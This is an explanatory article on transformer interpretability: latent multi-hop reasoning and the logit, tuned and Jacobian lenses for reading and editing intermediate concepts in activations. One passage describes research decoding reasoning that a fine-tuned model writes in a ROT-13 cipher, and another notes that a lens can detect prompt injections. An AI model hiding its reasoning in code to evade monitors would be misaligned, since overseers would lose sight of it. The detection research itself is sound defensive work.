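# Finding and editing unstated intermediate concepts in transformer activations

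## What an unstated intermediate concept is

An unstated intermediate concept is one that a language model uses to get from a question to an answer but that appears in neither. For example, the correct continuation of the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" is 8. To infer this, a model has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall how many legs spiders have, though the word "spider" is not in the text. If the model reasons this way, its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, must temporarily represent "spider". Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, try to find and edit such concepts in the activations.

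The spider prompt comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026. Their method, the Jacobian lens, turns an activation into a ranked list of words, and in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that list includes "spider". An intermediate concept can also be a number. When Claude Opus 4.5 completes "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, it computes the intermediate values 21 and 42 without writing them down.

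### From text to prediction

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. It then keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. A series of layers, often several dozen, updates these vectors one layer at a time. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result back in.

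This picture comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. What one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless some layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

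Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block. Attention moves information between positions, which is how "spins webs" can affect what happens at the final word, "is". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block is a small neural network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives one score per token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to one.

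Whatever one layer passes on to the next travels through the residual stream. That makes it the natural place to look for "spider".

### Two-hop prompts and hidden steps

The usual terms come from *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024), which uses the example "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The answer is Lula, because Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition" and Lula is his mother. This is a two-hop prompt, meaning that answering it requires first inferring one unstated concept. "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" is a one-hop prompt. If *r*₁ maps a song to its singer and *r*₂ maps a person to their mother, the answer to the two-hop prompt is *r*₂(*r*₁(Superstition)). The inner value, Stevie Wonder, is the intermediate concept, which Yang and colleagues call the bridge entity.

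A model can also write such steps out, as in chain-of-thought reasoning. For example, it might write "the animal that spins webs is a spider" before it answers. The intermediate concept is then visible in the text, and the sentence becomes part of the input for every token that follows. When the model has to answer at once, it must carry out the step within the computation that runs through its layers, and the concept does not appear in the text. Researchers call this latent reasoning. The two can also be combined. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) points out that if each written step covers two hops instead of one, a chain of thought of the same length can in principle cover twice as many hops.

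Many models are bad at latent two-hop reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% with two hops and 34% with three when the question was followed by a count from 1 to 300 as padding, and 46% and 18% without it. With four hops, every model was at or near chance. Small models trained from scratch do far worse. In the experiments of *Physics of Language Models*, models that recalled people's birth years almost perfectly mostly stayed near random guessing when the question referred to the person indirectly. Only the largest transformers, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50%, and they lost most of their advantage over guessing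 when 500 tokens of background text came before the question.

A right answer also doesn't prove that the model took the hidden step. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues ask models which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that has often seen Johansson's name near "United States" could give the correct answer, the United States, without ever computing 1984. One remedy is to teach the model invented facts that no training text can have linked. When Balesni and colleagues did this in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a natural one. This is good evidence that latent reasoning exists but works only in some cases.

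The same doubt applies to the spider prompt. Webs and eight legs must often appear together in text about spiders, so a model might go directly from one to the other without representing "spider". We have to examine its activations to find out whether it does.

### Concepts as directions

To find a concept such as "spider" in the residual stream, researchers look for a direction, which is a vector whose presence in the activation stands for the concept. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues observe that rotating the whole space, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, would produce a model that behaves identically. There is therefore no reason to expect a single entry of the residual stream to stand for "spider".

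On this view an activation is a weighted sum. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write it as

*h* = *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …

where each *W* is the direction of some feature of the input and each *x* says how strongly that feature is present. Early evidence came from word vectors, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". There is also a theoretical argument. Neural networks consist largely of linear operations, meaning multiplications by a matrix, and a linear operation can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature is a direction. Other formats would generally take more layers to decode.

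Projecting an activation *h* onto a direction *d* measures how far *h* points along *d*. If *d* has length one, the amount of *d* in *h* is the inner product *h*·*d*, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The projection is that amount times *d*. An activation has sizeable projections onto many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a picture of the Matterhorn, which might score high on "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid" and "peak".

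A model has to represent far more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions, but only as many directions as there are dimensions can be exactly perpendicular. Superposition is the proposed solution, in which the model represents concepts as directions that are almost perpendicular. A high-dimensional space has a huge number of these, and their small overlaps do little harm if few concepts are active at a time. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed this in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually active, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. It stored more than two, with some overlap, when each feature was rarely active.

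The overlap between directions causes interference. Suppose that in two dimensions "spider" has the direction (1, 0) and "web" the direction (0.6, 0.8). An activation with two units of spider and one of web is then (2.6, 0.8). Projecting it onto the spider direction gives 2.6 instead of 2, because "web" contributes the extra 0.6. The vector (1, −0.75) reads the amount correctly, because its inner product with the spider direction is 1 and with the web direction 0. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) generalize this distinction. They call the vector that a concept contributes to the activation its representation vector, here (1, 0), and the vector that recovers its amount its probe vector, here (1, −0.75). Accurate reading requires each concept's probe vector to be nearly perpendicular to the representation vectors of all the others, though the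 representation vectors themselves may overlap a good deal. The best direction for reading a concept therefore need not be the best one for writing it.

Garg and colleagues also show that if at most *k* of *m* features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to *k*² log *m* is enough to store all *m* features and read each one with an inner product. For a fixed *k*, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The number of dimensions needed grows roughly with the square of *k*, whereas nonlinear decoding would need only about *k* log(*m*/*k*).

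Directions are therefore a plausible format for concepts, and a well-tested one for some, but models may not represent every concept this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates the strong claim that models represent all features as directions from the weak claim that they represent some that way. The strong claim is false as stated, since researchers have found models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a spiral. The weak claim has plenty of support but is hard to refute, and evidence for one concept in one model does not establish it for other concepts or models. Whether a concept appears linear also depends on how the researcher defines it. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers could tell black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers instead classified stones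 by whether they belonged to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%.

### Encoded and used

Suppose a researcher finds a direction for "spider" and the activation on the web prompt projects strongly onto it. The concept is then encoded, meaning that someone with access to the activations can recover it. The model may still not use the concept, in the sense that its answer may not depend on it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) makes this point about probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. Because the probe and the model learn separately, a successful probe shows that the activations correlate with the property but does not show whether the model uses the property in its own predictions.

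Reading the activations alone cannot show whether a model uses "spider" to answer the spider prompt. A model could answer 8 through a shortcut from "webs" to "eight legs", and the description might still bring "spider" into the activations as a by-product. A researcher who only read them would then find "spider" each time the model answered correctly, just as in a model that does reason through spiders. To tell the two apart, the researcher has to change "spider", leave the rest alone, and see whether the answer changes. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant", Sonnet 4.5 answered 6.

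A probe can sometimes recover information from a model's activations even though removing that information doesn't lower the model's accuracy. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found an example in *Amnesic Probing*, using BERT, an early language model from Google. From BERT's final activations, a probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. When they removed every direction from which a linear probe could recover this information, BERT's accuracy at predicting words stayed at 94%. Probes also did well on part of speech (noun, verb and so on), but removing that information cut BERT's accuracy from 94% to 62%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%, so the number of directions removed doesn't explain most of the drop. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries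 in earlier layers, leaving only a residue in the final activations.

In newer models also, information that a probe can read from the activations may have little effect on the output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke down a truthfulness probe for Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, into smaller learned features. Only about 12% of the features that the probe weighted most were also among those to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing these shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a related pattern for category membership. In Qwen3 14B, the broader category could often be read with reasonable accuracy, but the directions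 that carried it only weakly affected the model's output.

Yang and colleagues used two-hop prompts to test separately whether LLaMA-2, an open model family from 2023, encodes the intermediate concept and whether it uses it. Changing the description in a prompt, for example from "the singer of 'Thriller'" to "the singer of 'Superstition'", raised the internal score for the intermediate concept, here Stevie Wonder, in about 70% of cases. In 60% of cases, raising that score further brought the model's answer closer to the one it gave when the prompt named the concept directly. Both effects occurred in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. Larger models were better at recalling the intermediate concept but no better at using it.

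Whether a model uses a concept that is readable from its activations can also depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish without naming the language, and could read "Spanish" from the activations whatever task they set. They then replaced it with "French". When the task was to name a famous author in the language of the passage, the replacement changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When the task was to continue the passage, the model still produced fluent Spanish. Continuing the text requires information about its language, so the model must also carry that information in some other form.

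Because of that possibility, a failed edit doesn't prove that the model ignores the information. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) describes a model that holds two copies of the same information. If the probe reads one copy and the model uses the other, an edit guided by the probe changes nothing. Information that a probe can barely read may also still affect the output. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found positions in the middle layers from which a probe could barely recover the count, but which still influenced the model's answer. In the final layers, the count was easy to read at the same kind of position but had no effect on the output.

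## Reading activations through the output vocabulary: the logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest way to look for an unstated concept is to turn an activation into words. The unembedding matrix does this after the last layer by scoring every token in the vocabulary. Researchers can also apply it at earlier layers and read off the highest-scoring tokens. A lens is a fixed map of this kind, from an activation to a ranked list of tokens. Unlike a probe, a lens doesn't require the researcher to choose a concept in advance, because any token in the vocabulary can appear in the list.

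### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It treats a middle layer as if it were the last. If *h* is the activation at that layer and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before unembedding, the lens computes

softmax(*W*_U norm(*h*)).

A logit is a token's score before the softmax. Each layer adds its result to the residual stream, so the vector that the model finally unembeds is *h*, the residual stream at the layer being read, plus the sum of all later updates. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens sets this sum to zero. Its top token is therefore the one the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

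*J-Space* (2026) tries this on a version of the spider prompt, "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", with Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers. In the lower layers, the lens gives bland continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". After layer 26, "spider" and "legs" appear, followed by "eight" at layer 29. "Spider" would be an odd word after "has", so the lens shows more than early predictions of the next word.

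The middle layers need not use the same directions as the last one. A model could rotate its residual stream at every layer and have the next layer undo the rotation, which would leave its predictions unchanged but make the logit lens produce gibberish. Residual connections make this unlikely, because a layer that adds nothing leaves the vector as it was, so directions tend to persist unless training favors changing them. The logit lens also omits few updates when it is applied near the end of the model. In GPT-2, the readouts approach the final prediction fairly steadily from layer to layer.

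Further from the end, the approximation gets worse. Belrose and colleagues describe three problems:

- The later updates don't average out to zero, so the last layers may rely on a constant that the lens leaves out.
- The geometry of the activations drifts with depth and often changes sharply at the final layer.
- A few entries of the residual stream vary far more than the rest, and they do so in some layers but not in others.

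How much this matters depends on the model. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, two open models from 2022, the lens's top token was often just the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favored some tokens over others. Belrose and colleagues quantified this bias with the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Averaged over many texts, the lens's token probabilities differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of a small and a large model from the Pythia family differed by only 0.0068 bits.

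One remedy is to approximate the effect of the omitted updates. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, show that the logit lens is the crudest member of a family of approximations similar to Taylor series. A Taylor series estimates a function near a point from its value there, then adds corrections for its slope, its curvature, and so on. The logit lens uses only the value. With higher-order corrections, Chen and colleagues got more meaningful readouts from GPT-Neo-2.7B. The Jacobian lens also uses slopes, but averages them over many texts.

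### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues instead learn the correction from data. Their tuned lens has a matrix *A* and a vector *b* for each layer, and computes

softmax(*W*_U norm(*Ah* + *b*)).

The matrix *A* maps the directions used at that layer to those used at the final layer, and the vector *b* substitutes for the average of the updates that later layers would add. Training starts with *A* as the identity, which leaves *h* unchanged, and adjusts *A* and *b*, but not the model's weights, to minimize the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's. Because the lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than human labels, training doesn't reward it for learning facts that the model hasn't learned.

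On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens and was much less biased. It also seems to rely on directions that the model itself uses. When Belrose and colleagues removed the directions that most influenced the lens, the model's output also tended to change disproportionately. They could also detect prompt injections, which are instructions planted in the input to hijack the model, from how the lens's predictions changed across layers, often with near-perfect accuracy.

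However, the training target makes the lens worse at finding unstated concepts. If the model's final prediction for the spider prompt is "8" with near certainty, the KL divergence is about −log₂ of the probability that the lens gives to "8". A lens that gave "spider" 0.6 and "8" 0.3 at a middle layer might describe the computation well, but its loss would be 1.7 bits, compared with 0.15 bits for a lens that gave "8" 0.9. Training therefore favors a matrix that turns any trace of spiders into a higher score for "8", the output that usually follows, even if the activation clearly contains "spider".

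In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tried the tuned lens on a prompt where the hidden step is "Mars" and the answer is "red". It gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onward, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks in some layers. They think the lens can infer early on what kind of token is coming and then lists the most likely token of that kind. In the earliest layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from *b* alone, which is the same for every input. Of the three lenses, the tuned lens was the best at predicting the output and the worst at recovering intermediate concepts.

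### Hidden steps in two-hop questions

In early 2024 two groups used the logit lens to look for the hidden step in two-hop questions. To test whether LLaMA-2 recalls Stevie Wonder, Yang and colleagues applied the lens at the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and used the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder" as their internal score. They did the same for 45,595 prompts of 52 types.

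To test the second hop, they had to raise the score without changing the prompt. They calculated whether a tiny change to the activation, in the direction that raises the score fastest (the score's gradient), would bring the model's answer closer to the one it gives to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". On average, the first-hop test succeeded about 70% of the time and the second-hop test about 60%, where chance is 50%, but the rates varied widely between types of question. When the prompt identified a country by its national anthem and asked for its president, the first test succeeded in 92–100% of cases and the second in 82–89%. The gradient test records only whether a tiny effect is positive or negative, so it can't show how much of the answer depends on the hidden step.

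Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, made larger edits. They first applied the logit lens to LLaMA-2-7B at the last token of the question and found that, on average, the intermediate concept's probability peaked at an earlier layer than the answer's. They then altered the activation so that the intermediate concept's score became the lowest of any token, while changing the other scores as little as possible. In layers 15 to 20, this edit lowered the probability of the correct answer. Lowering the scores of randomly chosen tokens in the same way had almost no effect.

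Li and colleagues also studied questions that the model got wrong although it could answer both halves separately. In 36% of a sample of 200, it gave the intermediate concept as its answer. For example, when asked for the head of state of the country where the artist ORLAN holds citizenship, it answered "France". In another 12%, it took a shortcut. When asked for the home country of the sport associated with the footballer Giorgio Chinaglia, it answered Italy, apparently because it linked Italy with Chinaglia rather than with football. In the examples they inspected with the lens, the intermediate concept was missing, was weak or appeared too late.

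If that is the cause, supplying the intermediate at the right place should correct the answer. Li and colleagues found that the attention blocks in layers 18 and 19 had the most influence at the last token. For each failure, they ran the model on the two-hop question and on the one-hop question that names the intermediate. They edited one weight matrix in the attention block so that the input from the two-hop run produced the output from the one-hop run. The share of questions for which the model preferred the correct answer to its original wrong one rose from 59.5% to 87.5%, and from 35.7% to 52.9% for paraphrases of the same questions.

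One of these patches corrected the model's answer about the nationality of the creator of C. Auguste Dupin, a fictional French detective. When asked where Dupin's creator died, the patched model also changed its answer from Paris to Baltimore, where Edgar Allan Poe died. The patch contained nothing about Baltimore, so it probably restored Poe as the intermediate concept rather than just inserting an answer.

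However, the logit lens can miss an intermediate concept that is present. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on questions from a set of 82,020, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". It used Patchscopes, a method that copies an activation into a separate prompt that makes the model generate a description of it. When a model answered correctly, Patchscopes recovered the intermediate, here John Lennon, from activations at the end of "the performer of Imagine" in 46–75% of cases, depending on the model. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the intermediate first appeared at layer 8 on average, and the final answer at layer 17. The intermediate was not among the logit lens's top tokens in those early layers. Patchscopes had more chances to succeed, though, because Biran and colleagues tried every layer of the second prompt and sampled three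 descriptions each time.

The second hop has to happen in later layers, which may not store the fact it needs. This could explain why models fail some questions even when they know both facts. Biran and colleagues tested this by copying an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that the model could run the layers in between again. This corrected up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong. That figure is an upper limit, because they counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked.

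Later work found the same sequence in other settings. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), probes recovered all the intermediates of four-hop questions from the last token, and shallower layers handled the earlier hops. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) tracked probabilities through the layers and found strong evidence of the intermediate by layer 5. The answer's probability rose only after that, at a later position in the question.

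### Hidden English

Researchers using the logit lens also found words in a language the model was neither reading nor writing. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English. They gave it prompts such as four worked examples followed by a French word to translate into Chinese. To make the readouts easy to compare, they chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations.

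For "fleur", the correct output is 花. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese words nor their English equivalents had noticeable probability. Around the middle, English words such as "flower" rose sharply, and the Chinese words overtook them only near the end. In the largest model, English led from about layer 41 to layer 70 of 80. Llama-2 behaved similarly when the output was German, French or Russian. The pattern was weaker when the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, because Chinese then rose alongside English.

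Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's middle layers don't translate into English but represent a concept that belongs to no language and lies closer to its English word because of the English training text. The lens can only output tokens, so it would label such a concept with the nearest one. It scores an activation by its inner products with the rows of *W*_U, so it can't detect any part of the activation that is perpendicular to them. Wendler and colleagues measured how closely the activations lined up with these rows overall. In the largest model, this stayed at around 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% as Chinese replaced English in the lens's output. Much of the activation therefore pointed in other directions while the lens output was "flower". They avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to match the model's final output, which wasn't English here, and that training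 would "optimize away" the English words they were looking for.

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, asked whether this leaning toward English could expose reasoning that a model writes in a cipher. They used ROT-13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, on 85,500 of its own responses, with the reasoning converted to ROT-13 and the answers left in English. They then tested it on 50 questions about state capitals. In one, the model had to name the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, without being told that she was Sally Ride or that the state was California. The model named the right person in its encoded reasoning 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7%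 of the time.

For each encoded word, Fang and Marks measured the probability the logit lens assigned to its English translation. This probability was low at layer 40, highest around layer 58, and lower again toward the final layers, where the model has to produce the cipher text. To reconstruct whole transcripts, they took the lens's top token at each position, dropped repeated words, and had a small Llama model rewrite the result as legible English. None of these steps requires knowing the cipher. A larger Llama model then compared each reconstruction with the true text. Reconstructions from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging over layers 54 to 62 hardly helped, but keeping only the tokens that scored high under the lens improved the result significantly.

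Fang and Marks picked layer 58 by checking the readouts against the true text, so the decoding was not entirely blind. The test was also a favorable one because, as they point out, light fine-tuning on translated versions of the model's own reasoning may leave its middle layers mostly unchanged. A code that emerged during reinforcement learning could be more complex and further from English. The model was also about to write the decoded words, though in cipher. A concept such as "spider" in the web prompt is harder to read because the model never writes it in any form.

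## How the Jacobian lens is computed

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) shows which words an activation tends to make the model produce, next or later in the text. "Spider" can therefore appear in the readout for the web prompt even though the model is about to produce "8". Like the tuned lens, the J-lens multiplies the activation by a matrix before unembedding the result. Researchers compute this matrix from the model's derivatives, averaged over many texts, rather than training it to match the model's predictions.

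### The definition

A derivative measures how fast one number changes when another does. A function that turns one vector into another has a derivative for every pair of input and output entries, and the Jacobian is the matrix of these derivatives. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the change in output entry *i* per unit of change in input entry *j*, for very small changes. For example, the function that turns (*a*, *b*) into (*ab*, *a* + *b*) has a Jacobian at (2, 3) with rows (3, 2) and (1, 1), so raising *a* by 0.01 raises *ab* by 0.03 and *a* + *b* by 0.01. At (2, 10) the first row is (10, 2), because the effect of *a* on the product depends on *b*. Similarly, the effect of changing one activation in a transformer depends on the rest of the text.

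Let *h*ₜ be the residual stream at position *t* after some layer ℓ, and let *z*ₜ′ be the residual stream at position *t*′ after the last layer. If we change *h*ₜ slightly and let the model run on, *z* can change at position *t* and at every later position, since attention carries information forward through the text but never backward. The Jacobian ∂*z*ₜ′/∂*h*ₜ describes this change for one text and one pair of positions. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues define the lens matrix for layer ℓ as its average:

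*J*ₗ = E[∂*z*ₜ′ / ∂*h*ₜ]

Here E stands for the average over source positions *t*, over target positions *t*′ from *t* onward, and over a corpus of texts. This gives one square matrix per layer, with as many rows and columns as the residual stream has entries. To read an activation *h* from that layer, the lens computes

softmax(*W*_U norm(*J*ₗ*h*)).

In effect, a single matrix replaces all the layers after ℓ. If that matrix were the identity, the result would be the logit lens.

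Apart from the rescaling, each token's score is the inner product of *h* with one row of the matrix *W*_U*J*ₗ. Gurnee and colleagues call these rows J-lens vectors. Each layer has one for every token in the vocabulary, so the lens also supplies a direction for "spider" that researchers can measure, add or remove. They call the set of sums of a few J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights the J-space. A concept whose name takes several tokens has no J-lens vector of its own.

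*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes the J-lens as an attempt to find out what a model is computing rather than what it will predict. The formula alone doesn't guarantee that the lens does this, because it measures only an average effect on later output.

### Why the average matters

On the spider prompt, slightly more "spider" in the activation should make "8" more likely, because the model uses the concept there to look up a number of legs. A Jacobian from that prompt alone would therefore mix this use with the model's general disposition to say "spider". In a story about an old cellar, the model would use the same concept differently. Averaging over many texts dilutes each of these uses, because most texts don't share it, but preserves the disposition to say the word, which is common to many texts.

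A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the residual stream has only two entries and the model doesn't rescale it. In the unembedding matrix, the row for "eight" is (1, 0) and the row for "spider" is (0, 1). At a middle layer, the activation is *h* = (1, 0). We compute the Jacobian in two contexts. In the first, which asks about legs, it has the rows (0.4, 0) and (1.2, 0.2). In the second, which doesn't, it has the rows (0, 0) and (0.8, 0.2). The average has the rows (0.2, 0) and (1.0, 0.2). Multiplying *h* by each matrix and then unembedding it gives these scores:

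| Matrix applied to *h* | "eight" | "spider" |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (logit lens) | 1 | 0 |
| Jacobian from the leg context | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Jacobian from the other context | 0 | 0.8 |
| Average Jacobian (J-lens) | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The logit lens decodes this activation as "eight" because it interprets the first entry at the middle layer as if it were at the last layer. The J-lens vectors are (0.2, 0) for "eight" and (1.0, 0.2) for "spider", so "spider" lies mostly along the first entry at this layer. "Spider" scores three times as high as "eight" in the leg context alone, and five times as high after averaging. If only one context in a hundred asked about legs, "eight" would score 0.004 and "spider" 0.804.

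Averaging doesn't remove every association. If strengthening "spider" in the activation made the model more likely to say "web" in most texts, "web" would also score high whenever the activation contained "spider". Effects can also cancel out. If a direction raises a word's output score by 1 in half of the contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the lens gives the word a score of 0 for that direction, even though the direction affects the output in every context.

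*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's invitation, offers another explanation of why the J-lens skips ahead to the answer less than the tuned lens does. A Jacobian measures the effect of adding a very small amount of a concept to the activation. The reviewer argues that this change is too small for the later layers to work out further consequences from it, so the lens shows only what is already in the activation.

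That seems only partly right. The derivatives also pass through the later layers, and in the toy leg context they include some of the activation's effect on "eight". Much of the protection against skipping ahead to the answer must therefore come from averaging over contexts where the answer is irrelevant.

### The algorithm

The lens relies on backpropagation, the procedure that developers also use to train neural networks. It starts from a single number that the model has computed and works backward through the layers to find how that number depends on everything that came before it. To find *J*, the algorithm of Gurnee and colleagues goes through the corpus as follows:

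1. Run the model on a text and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Choose one entry of the final residual stream and add up its values over all positions. A backward pass from this sum gives its derivatives with respect to every stored vector.
3. At each layer, average these derivatives over the source positions. This gives one row of the text's matrix for that layer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every entry of the final residual stream, which fills in the remaining rows.
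5. After processing all the texts, average their matrices.

Each backward pass computes derivatives for all layers, so computing the lens for every layer takes little more work than for the earliest layer alone. Step 2 can sum over all positions because a change at position *t* has no effect on earlier positions, so the derivatives at those positions are zero.

The definition averages over target positions, whereas the algorithm sums over them. If all texts are equally long, the two give the same readout, because they differ only by a constant factor, which the rescaling before unembedding removes. For texts of 128 tokens, the sum over target positions, averaged over source positions, is 64.5 times the average over all valid pairs of positions. *jacobian-lens*, the code that accompanies the paper, uses the sum.

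When *t*′ equals *t*, the Jacobian is the identity matrix plus a term for the later layers' response, because the residual stream carries *h*ₜ directly to the last layer. When *t*′ is later than *t*, *h*ₜ can affect that position only through attention, so there is no identity term. The identity term can make two lens matrices look more alike than they are. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a collection of lenses for an open model, compares directions from the trained model with directions from a randomly initialized one. Its notes report a cosine similarity (1 for parallel vectors, 0 for perpendicular ones) of 0.51, which fell to 0.008 after the identity term was subtracted.

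Small mistakes in the code are also easy to miss. Those notes describe four wrong attempts before one matched a published lens, and each wrong attempt gave plausible output. One used the vector entering a layer instead of the one leaving it, which produced the lens for the neighboring layer. That lens still had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the published one. Another error was including the last position of each text. No position follows it, so it contributes only a matrix close to the identity.

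### Data and computing cost

The default corpus is 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to a model's pretraining data. To find out how many sequences are needed, Gurnee and colleagues used prompts with a known intermediate concept and checked how often it appeared among a lens's top tokens at any layer. With 10 sequences, the J-lens already beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, and more data improved it modestly. According to the notes for *jacobian-lens*, about 100 sequences is usable.

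Comparing two lenses fitted on separate data shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of texts. For Olmo 3 7B, lenses fitted on separate samples of 25 documents each gave directions with a cosine similarity of 0.987, which measures only how repeatable the estimate is.

If the residual stream has *d* entries, each sequence requires *d* backward passes. For a model with *d* = 4,096, the full recipe takes about four million passes, although many can run in parallel. Using 10 sequences reduces the total to about 41,000. The invited reviewer considers 10*d* passes feasible even for frontier models.

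Two lenses for open models show how long this can take. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* used two machines, each with eight Nvidia H200 processors, to fit a lens for Inkling, a large model with *d* = 6,144. Each machine took about 526 seconds per sequence, running the backward passes in 96 batches of 64, and processed 125 sequences in 18.6 hours. A weighted average then combined the matrices from the two machines. The resulting lens covers 65 layers and contains about 2.5 billion numbers. Festyve, in *jspace-lenses*, reports fitting a lens for DeepSeek Coder 1.3B overnight on an Apple laptop, using 40 sequences at about nine minutes each.

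Random sampling can reduce the computation. Another collection, also called *jspace-lenses*, covers Llama 3.1 8B (*d* = 4,096) and uses 32 random projections instead of a separate backward pass for each output entry. Each projection mixes all the output entries with random weights. If *r* is a vector whose entries are +1 or −1 at random, the average of *rr*ᵀ*J* over many such vectors approaches *J*. The estimate is noisy with few projections and becomes less noisy with more.

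Once the matrices exist, reading an activation requires no more backward passes, and tracking a single concept takes only one inner product per activation.

### Variants of the recipe

The definition leaves several choices open. Gurnee and colleagues tested five versions of the computation on Sonnet 4.5, each with two averaging methods. They compared the versions by how well each recovered known intermediate concepts and by how much the model's output changed when they removed the corresponding directions from its activations.

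The general definition measures the effect at the last layer, but the default lens for Sonnet 4.5 measures it in the residual stream one layer earlier. Including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this layer mainly calibrates the next-token prediction and contains less about meaning. Stopping one layer early, combined with averaging by the mean, slightly improved the recovery of intermediate concepts.

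Changing an activation can affect both the information that attention moves and the positions it moves information from. The frozen-attention variant of the lens counts only the first effect, because its backward pass treats the attention pattern as constant. Removing the directions this variant gave sometimes changed the model's output more than removing the standard lens's directions did, which could make the variant attractive for editing.

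They also tried the median instead of the mean when averaging over texts, because a few texts can have unusually large Jacobians. Other versions left out texts or positions with extreme values, the first few tokens of each text, or positions followed by punctuation and other non-alphanumeric tokens. The results were fairly consistent across the main variants, and none of the changes to the corpus brought a meaningful improvement. Later refinements include the R-lens and the J++ lens.

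The range of target positions may matter more. The default lens combines the effects on the current position and all later ones. A present-only variant keeps only the current position and blocks attention between positions, while a future-only variant keeps only the later positions. According to the invited reviewer, variants limited to a single position were only mildly better than the logit lens at recovering intermediate concepts. Most of the J-lens's advantage in that test therefore comes from including later positions.

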